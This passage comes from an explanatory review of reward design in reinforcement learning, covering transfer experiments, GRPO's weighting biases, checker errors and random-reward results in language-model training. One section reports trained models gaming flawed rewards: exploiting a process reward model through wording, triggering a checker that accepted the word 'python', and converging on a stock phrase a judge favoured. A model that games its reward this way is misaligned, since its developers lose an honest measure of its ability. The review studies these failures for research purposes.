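| UR5-Reacher | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 69.7, 77.2, 75.4 | 57.3 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6, 62.9, 57.6 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 17.6 |

The best sparse-to-dense schedule beats the dense reward in every row, but it was picked from three schedules, which favors it in the comparison. The early switch performed about as well as the dense reward in four of the six rows. In LunarLander, the middle switch performed much worse on average and varied enormously between runs. It would be fairer to choose the switching time using one set of runs and measure its performance in another. LunarLander is also a poor example of a sparse reward, because its "sparse" version is the game's standard reward, which already includes points for descending and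 for each leg that touches the ground.

Park and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. In the cross maze, agents trained with two of the three goals and then had to find all three. In ViZDoom, a first-person game, they had to walk to the correct one of two objects, first in rooms with familiar walls and then in rooms with three new wall textures. The sparse-to-dense agents did best in both tests. But they also did better under the training conditions, and an agent that starts out better can score higher in a new room even if its performance drops just as much as the others'. Showing that a reward schedule improves transfer itself would require comparing the drop from training to test, preferably between agents that performed equally well in training.

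In the playroom maze, sparse-to-dense and sparse-only agents took more varied routes than agents with dense rewards. Park and colleagues conclude that early exploration gives the agent a better starting point for the dense stage. This is plausible, and the reward may therefore have helped mainly by changing the agent's experience. Every schedule used the same environments, so differences in the available levels can't explain the results, but the experiments don't separate the effects of the reward from those of the exploration it led to.

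Their other explanation concerns the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If a small change to the network's weights θ raises the loss only a little, the network is in a wide minimum, and some earlier studies of neural networks associate wide minima with better performance on new data. Park and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest increase in the policy loss L within a distance of 0.02:

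sharpness = max L(θ + ε) − L(θ), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.02

The results only partly support Park and colleagues' claim that the sparse-to-dense schedule finds the widest minima. In CartPole-Reacher, sharpness averaged 0.01 for the best schedule and 0.19 for the dense reward. In LunarLander, the averages were 7.5 and 8.7, a smaller difference than the variation between runs, while the middle switch averaged 1,232. In UR5-Reacher, agents with only sparse rewards had the lowest sharpness (0.09) but never learned the task. Park and colleagues suggest that these agents had hardly updated their networks, so low sharpness can be a sign that an agent has learned nothing.

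Sharpness is also hard to compare between different rewards, because scaling the rewards can scale the policy loss and its changes too. The dense and sparse-to-dense agents finish training on the same reward, so comparing those two is more informative than comparing either with agents that finish on a sparse reward. Even then, the experiments show at most that low sharpness and good performance sometimes occur together, not that one causes the other.

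### Choosing a reward by its results elsewhere

A designer can choose a reward by how well agents trained with it perform outside the training environment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the designer can train in one environment but gets only a final score from others. For example, a company might report how well an agent tested its network's security without revealing what the agent did there.

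They tested the idea on four simulated movement tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The training environment had standard physics. In 25 validation environments, they multiplied two physical quantities, such as body mass and floor friction, by numbers between 0.1 and 3. The agent learned from

r_ν(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

where φ lists the agent's sensor readings and actions, and ν gives each of them a weight. This addition is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best in the training environment. That is deliberate, since the best policy there may rely on its exact physics.

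As in the last section, the search has two levels. PPO first trains an agent on the original reward for 30 million steps. In each round, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES proposes 60 versions of ν, and PPO trains a copy of the agent on each for 81,920 steps. The program then measures the original reward each copy earns in the validation environments. CMA-ES uses these scores to propose new weights, and the best copy becomes the starting agent for the next round. A full search of 100 rounds takes about 490 million training steps.

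The next table shows the average return over five runs in 100 new test environments. With domain randomisation, PPO trains directly in the standard environment and all 25 validation environments, so it gets much more information from them than a single score.

| Task | PPO in one environment | Domain randomisation | Searched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
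| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

With ordinary PPO, the return rose in the training environment but stayed low in the test environments. With the searched reward, test returns rose along with validation scores. Usaratniwart and colleagues also increased the multipliers to 4.5, beyond the range used in the search. Performance mostly held up when only one of the two quantities was out of range, but dropped sharply when both were.

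None of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the experiment was too small to reach significance, however large the effect. With five runs in each group, the test can't give a p-value below 2/252, or 0.0079, even if every run in one group beats every run in the other. The corrected threshold was 0.00625. The comparisons with ordinary PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper both gave p = 0.0079, the lowest possible value.

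A more serious limitation is that the reward was not the only difference. The search trained thousands of policies and repeatedly kept the one that did best in the validation environments. Doing this with the original reward might also have improved the test scores. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that comparison. Until somebody runs it, the results support the search as a whole, but not the claim that the shaped reward made it work.

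A reward can also transfer by helping a new agent learn after the environment has changed. Zheng and colleagues reported in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020) that reward functions learned over many agent lifetimes could help other kinds of learners, and agents in environments with changed dynamics. They argue that a reward can capture what an agent should achieve, while a policy captures how to achieve it. In the corridor, for example, swapping the left and right controls would defeat a policy that had learned to press "right". A reward for getting closer to the coin would still be correct, and a new agent could use it to learn the new controls, though this would take further training. The designer should also test the reward with each new learner, since Booth and colleagues found that rewards often suit one algorithm much better than another.

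### A procedure for testing transfer

The experiments above suggest a way to compare candidate rewards. The designer should put agents trained on each reward through the same tests and score them all on the task objective rather than on their training rewards.

1. List everything that usually accompanies the reward in training, such as the goal's position, colour or surroundings. Change these one at a time, then put them in conflict, as with the red line and the yellow gem. For each change, estimate how often an agent that ignored the goal would succeed by accident.
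2. Block the route that the agent normally takes, while leaving another one open. Record whether the agent finds the goal, how long it takes and which places it visited in training.
3. Change how the environment responds to actions, for example by altering friction or mass. Start within the range used in training and then go beyond it, with one quantity at a time and with several together.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds per reward, and report the performance in training, the performance in each test and the difference between them. If the designer has used some of the tests to choose a reward, the final comparison needs new ones.

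When an agent fails one of these tests, scoring its behaviour in the test with the training reward function helps to identify the cause. If the score is high, the reward function needs correcting. If the score is low but the agent still moves skilfully, more varied training situations are a better first fix, since changing 2% of the levels made a large difference in CoinRun. A new reward function can help only if it distinguishes between goals that the old one treated as equal.

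A difference between two rewards in these tests could still come from the experience each agent collected. To check this, the designer can pool both agents' stored experience and train two fresh copies of an off-policy learner on it, one with each reward. The copies see the same states and actions, so exploration can't explain a difference between them. If both copies transfer equally well but the original agents did not, the reward probably affected transfer by changing which situations the agent visited. The stored experience has to cover the alternative actions well, because a learner that can't try anything new may badly misjudge actions missing from the data.

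## Setting rewards for language models

Most of the agents in earlier sections learned everything they knew from their rewards. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It can write fluent answers, some of them correct, before it receives any reward.

The question and the answer so far make up the state, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives only once, after the last token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code.

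A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is very sparse. A network with random weights would practically never earn it, but pretraining makes the reward usable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that training can't improve a model that never produces a correct answer, because the model has no signal to learn from.

### The starting model as a bias

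Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the one it started from. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some question, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The new policy π then maximises

Σ_y π(y)r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets its weight. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so the penalty keeps the policy close to answers that the model can score accurately. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the penalty also helps preserve abilities from pretraining.

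To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if they are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, and for any two answers a and b,

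π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

At β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The table shows how this changes the probability of a correct answer when it earns 1 and all other answers earn 0.

| Probability before training | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| one in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

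The same reward leads to very different behaviour depending on the starting model. The starting model also determines the relative probabilities of answers that earn equal reward. If a short correct answer was twice as likely as an equally rewarded long one before training, it is still twice as likely at the optimum. In the 3×3 grid, a coin toss decided between equally good paths, but here the preference comes from pretraining.

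With rule-based checks, designers often set β to zero. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary here because a rule stays accurate when the answers change. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so the formula no longer identifies a single policy. The starting model still matters, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified update in which each step multiplies a token's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the token's advantage and η is the step size. Two tokens with the same advantages therefore keep their relative odds, even without a penalty.

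### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A designer can reward the final answer (an outcome reward) or judge each step of the reasoning (a process reward). An early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with fewer labels. Process feedback, or something that approximates it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning. The paper generally recommends outcome feedback when the designer has a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise, for example in education, where the steps themselves matter.

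Outcome rewards became the usual choice for training models to reason. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making rule-based outcome rewards popular. Such rewards take little compute and need no human labels. Many researchers also assumed these rewards were hard to game, and the survey cites the DeepSeek-R1 paper as one example.

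Process rewards usually come from another learned model, which the policy can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of its reward gain, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another study, using a process reward model to score whole answers lowered a small model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 71% to 31%. Human labels contain errors too. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of human judgements on reasoning steps, in 2023, and about 20% of its labels are wrong.

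The way a program converts its estimates into rewards also affects what the model learns. Suppose the program estimates the chance V that a partial solution will end in the correct answer, and V rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. If each step earns V, the model can collect another 0.8 by adding a step that achieves nothing. Rewarding the change in V instead gives the useful steps 0.2 and 0.3 and the empty step nothing. This second reward is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, provided that V counts as zero after the last step. Like other shaping rewards, it guides the learner only if the learner credits individual steps rather than using just the total for each answer.

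### Errors in the checker

Rule-based checkers make mistakes as well. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, maths checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept faulty programs.

Random mistakes mainly affect how fast the model learns. Let ρ₊ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₋, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

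J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. The tolerance depends on the model, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. (The B in such names stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.)

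Mistakes in the reward are much more harmful when the model can learn to trigger them, because they then change which policy is best. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a checker that also accepted answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. In another study, a language model used as the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the outputs had become "Thought Process:". A checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of such a collapse, since the faulty rule may apply to very few answers at the start of training.

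### How GRPO weights its answers

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that appeared in 2024. GRPO needs no critic. For each question it samples a group of answers, scores them, and gives every token in answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing. PopArt also divides by a standard deviation, but it uses one value for a whole game, while GRPO calculates one for each question. With 16 answers of which eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the update. With only one correct answer it is 0.24, and the update becomes about four times as large. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly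 always solves.

GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the penalty is 0.01 per token for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one. Among correct answers, GRPO reinforces each token more strongly when the answer is short. It therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, although the reward has no term for length.

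Answers tend to grow longer as models train, and many people took this growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss for each answer by its length may account for some of the growth. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO objective doesn't contain it.

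Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation and replaces the answer's length with a constant. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The comparison tests both changes at once, so it doesn't separate their effects, but one would expect removing the length bias to shorten wrong answers.

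*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports this account. It reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. However, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same trends when it used the corrected method to repeat its experiments on learning from correct and incorrect answers, so the bias doesn't undermine every earlier result.

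Another variant, DAPO, gives every token in the group equal weight (*λ-GRPO*, 2025). In the example, each of the 1,100 tokens would have weight 1/1,100. *λ-GRPO* describes both corrections as rules of thumb and proposes learning the weights instead.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the right order. Razin and colleagues show that a policy can still learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

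Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the rewards differ by d. The expected reward then changes with the model's preference for the better answer at a rate of

p(1 − p)d

The variance of the reward is p(1 − p)d². At p = 0.5, a difference d of 1 gives a rate of 0.25, and a difference of 0.01 gives a rate of only 0.0025, although the ranking is correct in both cases. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this lower limit becomes ten times as long.

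As with the action gap of Sowerby and colleagues, a larger difference between options makes the better one easier to learn. The scale of the rewards alone could produce this effect, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. One came from a large existing reward model, which served as the true objective. Five came from less accurate reward models trained to imitate it. The researchers made the last by squeezing the large model's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

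| Training reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Imitation, trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True objective | 0.256 | 100% |
| True objective, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true objective much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions), an imitation even worked better than the true objective itself. Here too, a limited learner does better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal, but only temporarily. With longer training on an imitation, the true objective levels off sooner and may start to fall.

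Accuracy still matters. After one epoch, the gain in the true objective had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, although these figures come from only a few reward models. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in the true objective.

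The variance also depends on the policy, because it reflects only the answers that the policy is likely to give. So the best of the public reward models differed from one language model to another. Similarly, Booth and colleagues found that changing the learning algorithm in Hungry–Thirsty changed the ranking of rewards.

The same reasoning applies to a checker that gives 1 or 0. If the model solves a question with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Even with a perfect checker, the model therefore learns slowly from questions that are much too hard or too easy. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences but also enlarges any errors in a learned reward.

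### Gains from random rewards

Rewards that contain no useful information provide the clearest evidence that the starting model matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics that solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
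| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a result in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or rewards for incorrect answers, and some got worse. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

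A pretraining habit partly explains the Qwen model's gain. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

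Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. Making the Qwen model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by about 22 points. When the format reward applied only to answers without Python, it no longer helped the Qwen model. The incorrect reward still helped, so code can't be the whole explanation.

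It is less clear why random rewards push a model in any direction. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, every answer's advantage is zero on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% cannot reach it, because 20% more would be 108%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability, which could strengthen the model's existing habits.

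Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. But comparing absolute sizes makes this result less decisive. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in a different direction at each step and largely cancels out, while a small bias from clipping can add up over many steps.

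Their own explanation is that strong models produce few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. In a group of G answers with n correct ones, they define the damage as the credit that correct answers lose because the rewards are random. On average it equals

n(G − n)/G

For 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it also gives 1.75 when only two are correct. The result always equals the total credit that accurate rewards would have given. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why random rewards improve them.

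### Memorised test questions

The gains on MATH-500 may also reflect questions the model had already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers.

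Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. The results of Shao and colleagues are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

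Another weakness is that the starting score depends on the prompt format. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% with the question alone. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to about 70.8%, so it may mostly have recovered what it could already do without the format.

But memorised questions can't explain every case. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in a version of Llama-8B trained on a stronger model's outputs. This is weak evidence against memorisation, since they also report signs that both the original Llama and the stronger model had seen MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining.

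One version came from the end of main pretraining, and the other had a little more training on selected, higher-quality text. Mao and colleagues gave both the same answers to learn from and the same random rewards, with 16 runs each.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, earlier | Best final score, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.5% | 80.0% |
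| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The later version started at 13.5% and the earlier one at 2.5%. Since the data and rewards were identical, the difference in gains must come from the models. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because the same wrong answers earned rewards in both cases.

The best scores should be read cautiously. The average gain was 4.5 points and the best run reached 80.0%, which means that most runs gained very little or got worse. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, which the reward was supposed to leave out. The results therefore fit the unstable training that Wu and colleagues saw, and may explain why Shao and colleagues found no gain in the same OLMo family.

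A run with random rewards is a useful control for anyone testing a new reward. If the new reward does no better than the random ones, its apparent benefit probably came from the model or the prompt. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing several model families, and Wu and colleagues recommend using problems the models can't have seen.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

If random rewards can raise a model's score, accurate rewards may mostly bring out abilities that the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for this view, reporting that the starting model could already produce the reasoning found in the trained model's answers, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during training. It found that six training algorithms performed similarly in this respect, but that distillation, in which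 a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

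The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this narrowing, because correct answers to both problems become more likely at the optimum. The narrowing would have to come from how learning proceeds. If the model answers B correctly 2% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 answers to B contain a correct one. The model learns nothing about B from the other groups, while updates from A keep changing weights it also uses for B.

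Several results from Liu and colleagues fit the view that training mainly sharpens existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different prompt formats, and it averaged about 40% on five tests each time. Before training, it had scored 7.9% with one format and 33.1% with no format, so the apparent gain was about 32 points in the first case and 7 in the second. With another format, training on easy grade-school questions nearly doubled the model's accuracy on harder tests, which is more than such questions could plausibly have taught it. They also found that a Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning until it had further pretraining on mathematics.

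However, Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took the Qwen model beyond its original ceiling on their new arithmetic problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities. This might work as it did for the robot that learned to grasp a block before putting it in a box. Training on easier problems can make each skill reliable, so that solutions requiring several skills become common where they almost never appeared before.

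Whether this improvement counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. A language model assigns some probability, however small, to every possible text, so strictly speaking it could already produce any solution. If it gets only 16 or 256 attempts, the same improvement can look like a new ability. Researchers who report that training exceeded a model's ceiling therefore need to state how many attempts they used to measure that ceiling.

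Models with the same success rate can also differ in how much they are ready to learn. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that each solved 3.5% of their problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. The rewards were equally accurate for both models, but only one had learned enough in pretraining to make much use of them.

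Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training. Shao and colleagues support the sharpening view only for training at the scale of open-source projects. Much longer training gives a model more chances to combine skills and find rare solutions, so it could change the balance between sharpening and adding.
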